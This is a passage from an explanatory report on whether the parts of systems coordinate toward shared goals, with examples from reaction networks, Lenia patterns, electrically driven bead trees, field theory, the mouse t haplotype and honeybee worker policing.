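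Connected members may also work against each other. Peter and Ibrahim discuss a model of HIV infection with four kinds of cell: healthy cells, infected cells, immune precursor cells and the effector cells that develop from them. The effectors kill infected cells, but the precursors need infected cells to multiply and develop into effectors. All four together form an organization. Each could persist, and they depend on one another, but the infection and the immune response are hardly cooperating. If the continued presence of all four counted as their shared goal, any lasting standoff would count as concerted action.

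The same model shows that an organization need not be an attractor. A simulation starts with only healthy and infected cells. Peter and Ibrahim then add precursors, effectors develop, and all four kinds of cell are present for a while. With the rates they chose, both kinds of immune cell later die out. For a wide class of such models, every steady state corresponds to an organization, but the reverse doesn't hold. The reactions may be able to sustain a set of substances at some rates, while the actual rates lead the system to a different set.

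### Reactions that compensate

Busseniers and colleagues come closer to an example of concerted action when they add a substance x to a cycle in which two substances, b and c, turn into each other. Substance b destroys x and c produces it, and neither is used up in doing so. Suppose x settles at 10 units when there are 10 units of b and 20 of c. Adding 6 units of b speeds up the destruction of x, so its level starts to fall toward 6.25. But some of the extra b turns into c, which makes more x, and once b and c reach 12 and 24 units, x returns to 10. If the conversion between b and c were blocked, x would settle at 6.25.

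Here b and c contribute in opposite ways to one result, and the conversion between them keeps those contributions matched. The conversion corrects only some disturbances, because neither b nor c responds to x. If a warmer flask doubled the rate at which b destroys x and changed nothing else, x would fall to 5 and stay there. The steady level of x also does nothing for the rest of the network, so it lacks the support from other behaviour that Trestman's coherence requires.

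A second route to the same product can compensate more directly. Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022) call this duplication degeneracy in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, and list it among the mechanisms that make living systems more resilient than flames. Suppose a cell takes in 10 units of a nutrient a minute and turns it into b by two pathways, each handling 5. If a poison blocks one pathway, the nutrient accumulates until the other handles all 10, provided it has spare capacity. If each pathway had its own nutrient, the second would stay at 5, like the cellar pumps before they had float switches.

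Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, build complementarity into their account from the start. They describe linked self-organizing processes that would each undermine themselves alone, but that each produce conditions that support and limit the other. For example, a group of catalysts might make one another along with a molecule that assembles into a shell. The shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart while they replenish the supply of shell molecules. This is a much stronger requirement than having an attractor. Three clocks in three houses would fail it because no clock supports or limits the others.

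### Patterns that turn away from blind regions

Cool and colleagues looked for goal-directed behaviour in Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton. Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1, which a computer updates in small steps by a single rule. For each cell, the computer takes a weighted average U of the surrounding values. A function G turns this average into growth or decay, and the cell's value A changes to A + Δt·G(U), where Δt is the size of the step. The computer then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Certain starting arrangements produce compact patterns that glide across the grid and keep their shape.

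The researchers placed blind regions on the grid and excluded their cells from the averages. If a quarter of the weight around a cell falls in a blind region, the computer averages over the other three quarters. A blind region therefore only deprives nearby cells of information, and does not act as a wall or an empty space.

They tested four patterns in ten environments. In each environment, every pattern started at the centre and ran for 2,000 steps, once for each of 360 starting directions, giving 3,600 runs per pattern. Three of the four tended to turn away from blind regions. The Orbium, which survived best, began to turn left when it came near a blind region on its right, and turned more sharply as it got closer. Another often skirted the edge. A third sometimes collapsed into a pulsating shape when it met a region head-on, then moved off in the opposite direction. The fourth, S1s, fell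 apart on contact.

Cool and colleagues call the turning "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown, but they attribute it to the same dynamics that maintain the pattern's shape, not to any representation of danger. Each cell's average covers an area beyond the pattern's edge, so a blind region disturbs the pattern before the two touch. The pattern therefore starts to turn before contact, which looks like foresight. But as *A Matter of Time* points out, a system can compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor that keeps it going without anticipating anything.

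To find where the patterns were sensitive, the researchers placed a permanent three-by-three-cell blind patch at each active cell of each pattern in turn. They recorded how long the pattern took to recover, how distorted it became and how far its heading changed. A patch on one flank generally turned the pattern toward the opposite side.

The spots where a patch caused the sharpest turns lay next to spots where a patch destroyed the pattern or prevented it from recovering. In the Orbium, the fatal spots form a thin strip that starts at the centre of the front edge and widens into the core. The turning spots lie ahead of them, so they usually meet a blind region first. In S1s, patches were fatal along most of the front, which left it little chance to turn in time. None of the four turned sharply after a quick recovery with little distortion, although many slow, distorted recoveries also produced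 hardly any turn.

Cool and colleagues explain this by the shape of the basin. A pattern's attractor includes the same shape at every position and heading, so the pattern is equally stable whichever way it faces. A slight disturbance leaves it deep in the basin, and it soon recovers with almost the same heading. If a disturbance takes it close to the edge, it returns by a longer route and may end up facing another way. Similarly, in the cycle of b and c, the ratio recovers but the total can change. The researchers stress that this explanation doesn't guarantee that the pattern will turn away from a blind region rather than toward it.

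Mapping the edge of the basin would take too much computation, so they infer from the slow, distorted recoveries and the nearby fatal spots that a pattern came close to it. This evidence is indirect, and the results cover only four patterns and one kind of disturbance.

### One rule for every cell

A pattern in Lenia can have different components even though every cell follows the same rule, because identical parts can make different contributions in different places, as identical pumps do when their float switches are at different heights. The sensitivity maps show that place matters, since the same small patch turns the Orbium at one spot and destroys it at another. They don't show that the regions compensate for each other. A table falls if you saw through a leg but not if you saw off a corner of the top, yet its parts never adjust to one another.

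The way Cool and colleagues measure recovery can't show which regions of a pattern changed to make up for the damage. They sort the pattern's cell values from highest to lowest and compare the result with a typical list for that pattern. This lets them recognize a pattern wherever it is and whichever way it faces, but it discards the location of each value. Scrambling all the cells of an Orbium would leave the sorted list unchanged, even though the arrangement matters for survival, since the scrambled cells would probably not hold together for long.

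Orthogonality fails for a single cell, because the rule determines the cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbors, but it may hold for larger regions, because the left half of the grid can have many different arrangements whatever the right half contains. To test whether two flanks compensate, an experimenter could blind the right flank and, at each step, reset the left flank to the values it has in an undisturbed run. If the pattern recovered, the left flank's adjustments would not have been necessary. If it fell apart, the result would be harder to interpret, because the resetting is itself a disturbance.

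### Whether a goal must be far from equilibrium

Cool and colleagues accept much of Heylighen's account but object to his far-from-equilibrium condition. He uses it to exclude the marble in a bowl, the sort of case that troubled Nagel. Lenia has no variable that obviously stands for energy, so the condition would also exclude its patterns, even though they meet many of the classical criteria. Cool and colleagues would prefer to place the marble, Lenia's patterns and living things on one scale, based on features of their attractors and basins. They leave open whether such features are enough for a general measure.

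This is a good objection to requiring a flow of energy, but a weaker one to the reason for that requirement. Busseniers and colleagues contrast a ball that comes to rest in a pit with a state that takes continuing activity to maintain. A gliding Lenia pattern is more like the maintained state, since cells must keep growing at its front and decaying at its rear. Heylighen could require continual renewal instead of a flow of energy, and his account would then include the patterns and still exclude the ball.

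Neither version of the condition requires coordination. In the simplest example from Busseniers and colleagues, one substance enters at a constant rate and leaves at a rate proportional to the amount present. Similarly, an idealized bath that gains 10 litres a minute from the tap and loses a tenth of its contents a minute through the drain would settle at 100 litres. If someone scooped out 30 litres, it would return to 100. The level depends on a constant flow, and Busseniers and colleagues would count the steady amount as a goal, but the network contains only one substance.

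## Metal beads in an electric field: parts steered by one outside cause

Small metal beads in a dish of oil can form a pattern that lasts only while electric charge flows through it. De Bari, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures*, put two such patterns in one dish and held one back with a magnet. The other then drew more current, much as a speaker's upper lip moves further when a motor pulls on the jaw. The researchers conclude that nonliving things can coordinate for a shared end. But a single power supply drives both patterns, so each may only be responding to the same electrical conditions.

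### Two bead trees in one dish

Charge from an electrode 5 centimetres above the oil collects on the oil and the beads. The electric field pulls the beads toward a grounded electrode in the dish, where they link into chains that the researchers call trees. A tree swings from side to side on its base because charge keeps building up on the oil and the tree keeps draining it to ground. If the supply of charge stops, the tree falls apart. Physicists call this kind of pattern a dissipative structure.

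In the 2021 experiment, De Bari and colleagues laid out two trees of five beads each, with separate grounding electrodes to measure each tree's current. They applied 26,000 volts, and the two trees together carried 2 to 3 millionths of an ampere. Tree 2 was all aluminium, but Tree 1 ended in a chrome bead, which a magnet attracts. After a ten-minute warm-up, both trees swung freely for ten minutes. The researchers then raised a magnet under the dish to hold Tree 1 away from the source of charge and from Tree 2 for another ten minutes. They ran four trials at each of three distances.

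| Distance between bases | Change in Tree 1's current | Change in Tree 2's current | Change in Tree 2's swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | −0.76 | +0.55 | +0.48 mm |
| 5.9 cm | −0.79 | +0.30 | +0.58 mm |
| 10 cm | −0.77 | −0.05 | +0.08 mm |

At 2 centimetres, Tree 2 drew more current, swung about 6 per cent wider and moved half a millimetre closer to the source. At 5.9 centimetres, the rise in its current just missed statistical significance, and the tree moved slightly away from the source. The researchers had not expected this movement and attributed it to the layout of the dish. At 10 centimetres, Tree 2 did not respond. The magnet reduced Tree 1's current by about the same amount at every distance, so a weaker disturbance can't explain why Tree 2 responded less at greater distances.

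The free phase always came first, so a gradual drift in the oil or air could have looked like compensation. But a drift should also have appeared at 10 centimetres, and it didn't. More seriously, the paper doesn't report the pair's total current in each phase, and the total can't be worked out from the standard deviations because each tree has its own scale. The results therefore show that Tree 2 gained when Tree 1 lost, but not how much of the loss Tree 2 made up.

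### Entropy production as a goal

Movement scientists also call a motor synergy a coordinative structure. De Bari and colleagues say such structures have three properties: the components influence one another, they reorganize flexibly when circumstances change, and their organization serves a function, as when fingers close around an object. They find all three in the bead trees. Each tree alters the charge that moves the other, Tree 2 moves differently once the magnet holds Tree 1, and this change in movement brings in more current.

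The supposed function is to produce entropy as fast as possible. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can do no further work. The trees produce it at the rate

Σ = VI/T,

where V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. At 26,000 volts, 2.5 millionths of an ampere and 293 kelvin (20 °C), the rate is about 0.0002 watts per kelvin. Because the voltage and temperature hardly change, entropy production simply rises and falls with the current. A tree needs current to stay in one piece, so the researchers compare its movements to foraging. They say the trees coordinate by virtue of a shared "goal" of maximal entropy production, "much like the joint action of organisms with shared intentions".

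The experiment can't single out entropy production as the goal, because any movement that raises it also raises the current. It also doesn't show that the trees reach a maximum, which would require comparing the arrangement they settle into with the others open to them. Earlier work that De Bari and colleagues describe comes closer to this. When experimenters moved one of two trees out of its settled position, the total current fell, then rose again as the trees moved. This is a form of persistence, but a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after being pushed also has it.

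De Bari and colleagues simulated the trees as two beads moving along a line of charge. Their equations include the supply and drainage of charge, the drag of the oil and the electric and magnetic forces, but no term that rewards entropy production. The second bead still draws more current when the magnet holds the first, so ordinary forces are enough to produce the compensation. This doesn't prove that the trees have no goal, since a complete physical model of a chicken wouldn't need a term for wanting grain either.

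Producing entropy quickly is also an odd goal for something that has to last, given the self-undermining tendency that Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe. If the researchers charged the dish once and then disconnected the supply, the trees that produced entropy fastest would also use up the charge fastest. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) look for a simple form of purpose in complementary processes, but the two bead trees are nearly identical and compete for the same charge, like rival bakeries on one street. When one bakery closes, the other sells more bread, but not because it is trying to keep up the street's total.

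### Gaining without adjusting

A simplified version of the simulation shows how a tree can gain current without changing what it does. Suppose that a patch of oil holds y units of charge. The supply adds 0.1(100 − y) units a second, and each of two nearby trees drains 0.1y. The charge is steady when

0.1(100 − y) = 0.1y + 0.1y,

which gives y = 33.3. Each tree then draws 3.3 units a second, or 6.7 between them. If a magnet pulls the first tree out of reach, the charge rises to 50 and the second tree draws 5. Its current has gone up by half although it hasn't moved. The total has nevertheless fallen by a quarter.

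Distance matters in this calculation, as it did in the dish. If the first tree starts so far away that it drains only 0.001y from the patch, removing it raises the second tree's current from 4.98 to 5, which would be hard to detect.

De Bari and colleagues think Tree 2's wider swing probably caused its extra current. They may be right, but Tree 2 would have gained some current anyway from the charge that Tree 1 left behind. An experimenter could separate the two effects by clamping Tree 2 in place before raising the magnet. If its current still rose just as much, its movement would have contributed nothing.

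### Screening off a common cause

A common cause leaves a recognizable pattern in the data. Suppose Ann and Ben live at opposite ends of a town and have never met. The table shows when they carry umbrellas over 100 days.

| Weather | Both | Only Ann | Only Ben | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wet days | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 50 dry days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| All 100 days | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

Ben carries an umbrella on 68 per cent of the days when Ann does, and on only 32 per cent of the days when she doesn't. Someone who didn't know about the weather might suspect that they had an arrangement. But on wet days Ben carries one 80 per cent of the time whether or not Ann does, and on dry days 20 per cent of the time. Once the weather is known, Ann's umbrella gives no further information about Ben's. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this screening off. In symbols, if A and B are the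 two events and C is the shared factor,

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

On wet days, for example, the joint probability equals the product of the two separate probabilities (0.64 = 0.8 × 0.8). When a shared factor that acts on both parts screens off their correlation in this way, a common cause is enough to explain the correlation.

In the bead experiment, the condition of the air and oil is a common cause that affects the current in both trees. On a day when conduction is poor, both currents might be low even if the trees didn't influence each other. De Bari and colleagues removed this variation by standardizing the currents within each trial.

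The test needs more care when the parts also change the shared factor. In the calculation above, the second tree draws 0.1y whatever the first is doing, so the trees are independent given the amount of charge, just as Ann and Ben are independent given the weather. Yet moving the first tree raised the second's current by half. The statistics are the same whether a shared factor drives both parts or one part acts on the other through it. Sweat glands and skin vessels that respond only to core temperature would also be independent at any given temperature, even though they compensate for each other by changing it.

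Changing one part can show whether the parts affect each other or only respond to the same outside cause. If someone hands Ann an umbrella on a dry day, Ben is no more likely to carry one. But when the magnet pulled Tree 1 aside, Tree 2 drew more current, so the trees were not just responding separately to an outside cause. De Bari and colleagues list three conditions that are together enough for this kind of compensation: the elements share a field, they respond to it, and their activity alters it. Ann and Ben don't meet the third condition, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

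Holding the shared factor constant is also different from selecting records in which it happened to be constant. Suppose two taps each feed a tank at 10 litres a minute, and someone tosses a separate coin for each tap to decide whether to open it. Whenever the total inflow is exactly 10 litres a minute, one tap must be open and the other closed. Selecting only those records therefore makes the taps perfectly correlated, even though neither influences the other. To avoid this, an investigator should control the shared factor from outside where possible.

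Even that wouldn't fully separate the trees, because in the simulation the two beads also repel each other directly. Pulling Tree 1 away weakens its push on Tree 2, which may let Tree 2 swing into the gap. That movement would come from a fixed physical linkage, not from a response to the shared charge. The researchers could run the simulation without the repulsion to see how much of the effect remains.

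The trees respond to each other, and their responses partly offset a loss of current. But like Bedau's magnetic pendulum, they fall short of concerted action because physical law fixes the force on a tree for each arrangement of charge. Nothing in the dish corresponds to the change from "bab" to "baz", which changed the speaker's response to the same pull. De Bari and colleagues suggest that some error correction in living things may come from physical layout and not from explicit control. This modest conclusion holds up better than the talk of a shared goal. If it is right, one finger's compensation for another is weak evidence of a goal until someone rules out this simpler source.

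### Field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks that outside causes make goal-directedness possible, whereas this report has so far treated them as a rival explanation to rule out before calling parts coordinated. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that all seemingly goal-directed systems share one arrangement, in which an entity moves inside a larger structure that directs it in a general way without precisely determining what it does. His examples include animals looking for food, torpedoes, growing embryos and people pursuing their aims. He and Gunnar Babcock have since developed this idea as field theory, in which a "field" can be any physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and acts on it, such as sunlight, a chemical gradient or the wall of a balloon.

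A young sunflower follows the sun from east to west. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, accept that the plant needs internal machinery to detect light and to bend its stem by uneven growth. But this machinery contains no information about where the sun is, so it can't provide direction. In a greenhouse with a fixed light, the daily tracking stops. The surrounding light also explains persistence and plasticity, since it guides the plant wherever its head is pointing. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, imagine a passing animal bending the stem the wrong way and the light bringing it back.

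Experiments on dung beetles support the idea that goal-directed things depend on an outside guide. A beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles don't steal it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe experiments in which researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the night sky. The shielded beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way walked straight. This is good evidence that these beetles depend on an outside guide, but it doesn't show that every goal-directed thing does.

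If field theory is right, a system can have a goal without coordination among its parts. A marble in a bowl has no parts that need to act together, yet under the theory it is goal-directed to a very small degree. A row of sunflowers turns in step, but once the sun's position is known, the way one plant turns doesn't help predict how its neighbours turn. Each plant would follow the sun just as well alone.

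A sunflower needs more than guidance to turn, however. Its stem bends west only if the east side grows faster than the west side, though this difference alone doesn't show that either side adjusts to the other. Field theory classes their growth as mechanism, which is necessary but gives no direction. The theory therefore leaves open whether some systems can follow a field only if their parts cooperate.

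Coordination matters more in the theory's account of agency. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) compare a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but only the second does so as an agent, because the wish for quiet that directs her muscles is part of her. On this account, a wish that drives both arms could explain why her strokes match, even if neither arm responds to the other. The wish would be a common cause inside the agent.

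The same reasoning implies that a beetle wandering with its eyes covered is more of an agent than one following the sky, since less of its direction comes from outside. Babcock and McShea accept this, and add that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency. The wandering beetle may well be freer of outside control, but the example counts against the definition for anyone who sees agency as the ability to pursue goals.

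### Objections to field theory

The most common complaint is that the theory counts too many things as goal-directed. It includes a rock falling down a well, because gravity directs the rock to the bottom. According to *Living systems are targeted*, a critique of the theory, this ignores the difference between processes that simply end in greater entropy, like the rock's fall, and those that use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium, as a living cell does. The bead trees fit neither description well, since they stay away from equilibrium only because a power supply keeps them there.

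McShea and Babcock reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A marble has one level of organization, a solid object in a gravitational field, whereas a beetle has many nested levels and many parallel systems. They add that anyone who reserves goals for living things has to explain why goals appeared exactly when life did. This is a fair challenge to a sharp boundary, but their scale seems to measure complexity rather than goal-directedness. A marble reaches the bottom of its bowl more reliably than a bacterium finds food, yet the bacterium ranks higher. Bedau's pendulum, with its waterfall and bridge traffic, raises the same doubt.

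Critics can also object that almost anything could count as a field. Babcock and McShea test the concept on caribou, whose migrations often depend on mosquitoes. Each mosquito is far smaller than a caribou, but Babcock and McShea count the whole swarm as the field. At their summer peak, the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic weigh about 96 million pounds (44,000 tonnes), and they can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. The herd moves toward areas with fewer mosquitoes, as a cell might move along a chemical gradient. Babcock and McShea also argue that "field" is no broader a term than "mechanism".

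The answer works for mosquitoes, because researchers can measure their density and check whether herds move away from areas where it is high. It is less convincing for human intentions, which Babcock and McShea also treat as fields that surround and direct conscious thought. They concede that neuroscientists know little about how intentions lead to thought and action, but still place the burden of proof on those who disagree.

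Guidance from inside the organism is a further difficulty. A young sunflower, for example, turns back to face east at night, before the sun has risen. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that the plant has a daily clock, and McShea and Babcock describe such rhythms as fields that lie inside an organism but outside the smaller parts they guide. This is consistent, but "external" then no longer means external to the sunflower, and almost any internal source of direction could count as an external field.

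Babcock and McShea offer the theory as an observed regularity, not a definition, so a counterexample should be possible. The Watt governor may be one. The weight of its arms and their linkage to the valve set the speed the engine settles at, and no surrounding field contains that target. A defender could answer that the engine is a larger structure directing the valve inside it, but the engine's motion supplies only its present speed, not the speed it returns to.

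## Mouse genes that favour themselves: parts with conflicting interests

One gene in an animal can gain from another's loss, unlike the arms and valve of a steam engine's governor, because the animal's sperm or eggs may pass on one gene more often than another. Biologists say that a gene has an interest in whatever increases the number of its copies in later generations, though it doesn't want anything. The genes in a mouse share most of their interests, since all of them gain when the mouse finds food or escapes from a cat. But some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which spreads by disabling sperm that lack it.

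### How the t haplotype reaches most of a male's offspring

A haplotype is a set of gene variants that usually pass to offspring together. A mouse has two copies of chromosome 17, one from each parent, and the t haplotype is a variant of about a third of that chromosome. Four of its segments are reversed, which largely prevents it from exchanging pieces with an ordinary copy, so its genes stay together.

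A male with one t copy and one ordinary copy passes t to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring, as Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*. The expected share is about half, because he makes equal numbers of sperm with each copy. Such biased inheritance is called meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs. Females pass t on at the ordinary rate of one half, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*.

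The bias arises because t carries genes for both a poison and an antidote. Developing sperm share fluid, so the products of at least four t genes reach all of them, including those with the ordinary chromosome. These products disturb the signals that control the tail, so the sperm swim less directly. Another t gene makes an altered protein that partly restores normal swimming, but this protein stays inside the sperm that carry t.

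Amaral and Herrmann (2021), in *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa*, examined the DNA of individual sperm from carrier males, including more than 100 that swam directly and more than 100 that didn't. Most of the direct swimmers carried t, and most of the others carried the ordinary chromosome. The researchers then treated sperm with a low dose of a drug that inhibits RAC1, one of the overactive signalling proteins. After half an hour, how well a sperm swam no longer depended on which chromosome it carried. This is good evidence that t gains its advantage by impairing rival sperm, because those sperm swim well once the signal is closer to normal.

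The antidote doesn't seem to work completely. In *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice*, Winkler and Lindholm (2022) compared the fastest quarter of the sperm from 34 carriers with the fastest quarter from 46 other males. The carriers' fastest sperm, which should mostly have been t sperm, swam more slowly and less straight. Unlike Amaral and Herrmann, Winkler and Lindholm found no sign of two distinct groups of sperm in carriers. But they measured sperm after two hours of incubation and couldn't tell which ones carried t, so Amaral and Herrmann's DNA tests are better evidence that t sperm outswim the other sperm from the same male. Even so, t sperm could still swim worse than sperm from an ordinary male.

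This matters when a female mates with both a carrier and a non-carrier. If half of the carrier's sperm were useless and the rest were normal, he should father a third of her pups. Winkler and Lindholm cite experiments on two variants of t in which carriers fathered only 13 and 24 per cent. Even if all of those pups inherited t, it would reach at most 24 per cent of the litter, whereas an ordinary chromosome from one of two equally successful males would reach 25 per cent. Drive therefore seems to benefit t only when a carrier's sperm have little competition.

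The harm is greater when both parents carry t. Pups that inherit the same variant of t from both parents die before birth. In the Swiss population that Winkler and Lindholm's mice came from, carrier males pass t to 90 per cent of their offspring, so a litter from two carriers should divide as follows.

| | Father passes on t | Father passes on ordinary copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mother passes on t | 45% (die) | 5% |
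| Mother passes on ordinary copy | 45% | 5% |

With fair inheritance from both parents, 25 per cent would die. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013) found that litters from two carriers were 40 per cent smaller at birth, close to the 45 per cent in the table. They also found that drive depended on the mother, perhaps because the eggs or reproductive tracts of carrier females favour ordinary sperm. Pups that inherit two different variants of t can survive, but the males are sterile.

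The genes within t complement one another. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of biased inheritance in mammals, explains that t has an advantage only if it carries both the poison genes and the gene that responds to them. So parts can work well together and still harm the larger system they belong to.

### Unity of purpose

Biologists often explain an animal's behaviour as though the animal were pursuing a goal. Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees that eat eggs laid by other workers because they "want" the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. He treats this as shorthand for an explanation of why the behaviour evolved, and doesn't think a bee literally wants it.

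Okasha argues that this shorthand makes an assumption that talk of functions doesn't. Functions belong to separate traits, such as a mouse's whiskers or its fear of cats, whereas a goal belongs to the whole mouse. A biologist can go from describing functions to attributing a goal only if the traits evolved because they contributed to one overall result, the animal's success in leaving descendants or in helping relatives to leave them. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose, an idea he developed in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) and restates in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Unity of purpose requires the genes behind the traits to have nearly the same interests, since otherwise some traits would evolve to work against others.

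Okasha compares this with unity in a person, whose goals should be broadly consistent with one another and whose actions should tend to further them. An animal can fall short in either way. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The male's courtship serves his reproduction, but his sperm production serves the X chromosome at the expense of his other genes, as though he had two conflicting goals. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. The gene could spread, but no one could explain the killing as a way for the mouse to leave more surviving young.

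A third example shows most clearly what unity of purpose adds to coordination in behaviour. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. A grazing sheep is then more likely to swallow the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The ant's legs and jaws work together to get it to the tip and keep it there. If the ant adjusted its grip when someone bent the grass, that would be further evidence of coordination, but it wouldn't show that the climb benefits the fluke rather than the ant, which does benefit from its own foraging.

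Trestman's requirement of coherence would also single out the ant's climb, since the climb supports nothing else the ant does. The t haplotype is harder for Trestman to accommodate, because its effect on sperm need not disrupt a mouse's feeding, sleeping or running away. Someone who watched a carrier male all day might find its behaviour coherent. A biologist would find the conflict by counting which chromosomes its offspring inherit.

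### Fair division and suppressor genes

Fair meiosis aligns the interests of different genes. If a male has ten pups, an ordinary gene variant carried on one of his chromosomes reaches about five of them. A variant therefore reaches more pups if it helps him have more, and fewer if it reduces their number. The t haplotype is an exception, because if it reaches 90 per cent of his pups, it reaches more than five even when he has only six.

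More generally, suppose a variant reaches a share k of a male's offspring and reduces their number by a fraction s. While it is rare, and if it does no harm in females, it spreads when

k(1 − s) > 1/2.

If a male with one copy of t passes it to half his offspring, as in fair meiosis, t can't spread if it does any harm. If he passes it to 90 per cent of them, it can spread even if it reduces his number of offspring by up to 44 per cent. As t becomes common, carriers mate with each other more often, so more embryos inherit two copies and die. Presgraves and colleagues report that the share of mice carrying t ranges from zero to about 30 per cent across populations.

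Genes on other chromosomes don't share in this gain, because they reach half of a carrier's pups whether or not those pups inherit t. They lose when he has fewer pups, so selection favours any variant elsewhere in the genome that blocks the drive. Presgraves and colleagues describe such a suppressor in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. The gene *Dox*, on the X chromosome, disrupts the development of sperm with a Y, so that more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. The gene *Nmy*, on another chromosome, produces small RNA molecules that silence *Dox* and restore equal numbers of sons and daughters. When males are scarce, each one fathers more offspring on average, so genes on most chromosomes other than the X gain by restoring sons.

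*Nmy* began as a copy of *Dox*, the gene it suppresses. It also hides the conflict, because a biologist who counted the offspring of a fly with both genes would find the same ratio as in a fly with neither. But if *Dox* entered a population without *Nmy*, perhaps through a laboratory cross, the bias would return. Presgraves and colleagues think that drive is more common than biologists once thought, partly because suppression makes it hard to notice. Fair inheritance is therefore weak evidence that a genome contains no conflict, just as a steady body temperature is weak evidence that a person's effectors aren't working against each other.

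### Organisms as units of cooperation

David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. In *Beyond society* (2009) they argue that many traits biologists commonly use to define organisms aren't essential, including physical contact between the parts, close genetic relatedness and membership in one species. *The social organism* develops the idea and describes an organism as a "concerted cluster of adaptations, nearly all directed toward the same end".

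Cooperation requires more than mutual influence. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, Queller and Strassmann (2016) point out that a malaria parasite and its host affect each other's bodies in many ways, yet nobody thinks they form one organism, because each has evolved to thwart the other. An aphid and the *Buchnera* bacteria in its cells do count as one organism. The bacteria supply amino acids missing from the aphid's diet, mothers pass the bacteria on in their eggs, and neither partner can survive alone. Because the two reproduce together, a bacterium that harmed its aphid would usually harm its own chances of reproducing.

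Reproducing together isn't enough, as the t haplotype shows. Queller and Strassmann conclude that an organism also needs some means of limiting conflict, such as fair meiosis, though a little conflict can remain. Their account is close to Okasha's, but he asks when biologists can treat an animal as an agent, while they ask which collections of living things are organisms. They can therefore apply their test to a beehive.

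### Honeybees that destroy each other's eggs

Worker honeybees can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Visscher describe the resulting conflict in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), using relatedness, a measure of how many genes two animals share through recent descent. The table extends their figures to queens with different numbers of mates, assuming each mate fathers an equal share of the workers.

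| Males the queen mated with | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

A worker is always most closely related to her own sons, so she could gain by laying eggs. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which makes a worker more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so she could also gain by destroying other workers' eggs. In Ratnieks and Visscher's experiments, workers discriminated strongly against worker-laid eggs, a behaviour known as worker policing.

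Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often this happens in colonies with a queen, using differences in an enzyme to tell workers' eggs from the queen's. Workers had laid about 2.8 per cent of the male eggs collected within two hours, but only 0.3 per cent of those left overnight for up to 16 hours. In a separate test, worker-laid eggs disappeared fast enough that half would be gone in about 27 minutes. Working backwards, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of a colony's male eggs, with a plausible range of 4 to 14 per cent.

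Fewer than one in 100 of these eggs develop, and only about one in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son. Roughly 0.01 per cent of workers lay eggs, or four bees in a colony of 40,000. The colony therefore looks almost completely united if we count adult males, but noticeably less so if we count eggs.

Policing, like fair meiosis, makes it hard to gain at the rest of the group's expense. But meiosis usually prevents unfairness from arising, while under policing bees still lay eggs that other bees soon destroy. Visscher concludes that continuing conflict among the workers maintains their cooperation. Queller and Strassmann still count a honeybee colony as an organism, because the remaining conflict appears to be very small.

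Why policing evolved affects whether its result counts as a shared goal. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts an explanation based on relatedness with one based on efficiency, in which workers police because egg-laying by workers makes the colony less productive. If relatedness is the whole explanation, each policing worker favours her closer relatives, and the colony's order could result from separate aims that happen to agree. If efficiency matters too, the workers have a common interest in the colony's output. Species whose queens mate only once can help to distinguish the two explanations, because relatedness alone would give their workers no reason to prefer the queen's sons to their nephews.

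### Whether coordination needs shared interests

Animals can coordinate closely without sharing evolutionary interests. Some ants capture the pupae of another species, which grow up to work in their captors' colony. Queller and Strassmann note that these colonies run quite harmoniously, although the captives sometimes rebel. Similarly, a reed warbler responds to the calls of a young cuckoo. Queller and Strassmann don't count either pair as an organism, because they require each partner to have evolved to benefit the other. That requirement is sensible for defining organisms, but it doesn't make the warbler's response to the chick any less coordinated.

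Shared interests don't guarantee coordination either. Aphids can reproduce without mating, so two aphids on different plants can be genetically identical and have the same genetic interests. But if one stops feeding, the other keeps feeding as before.

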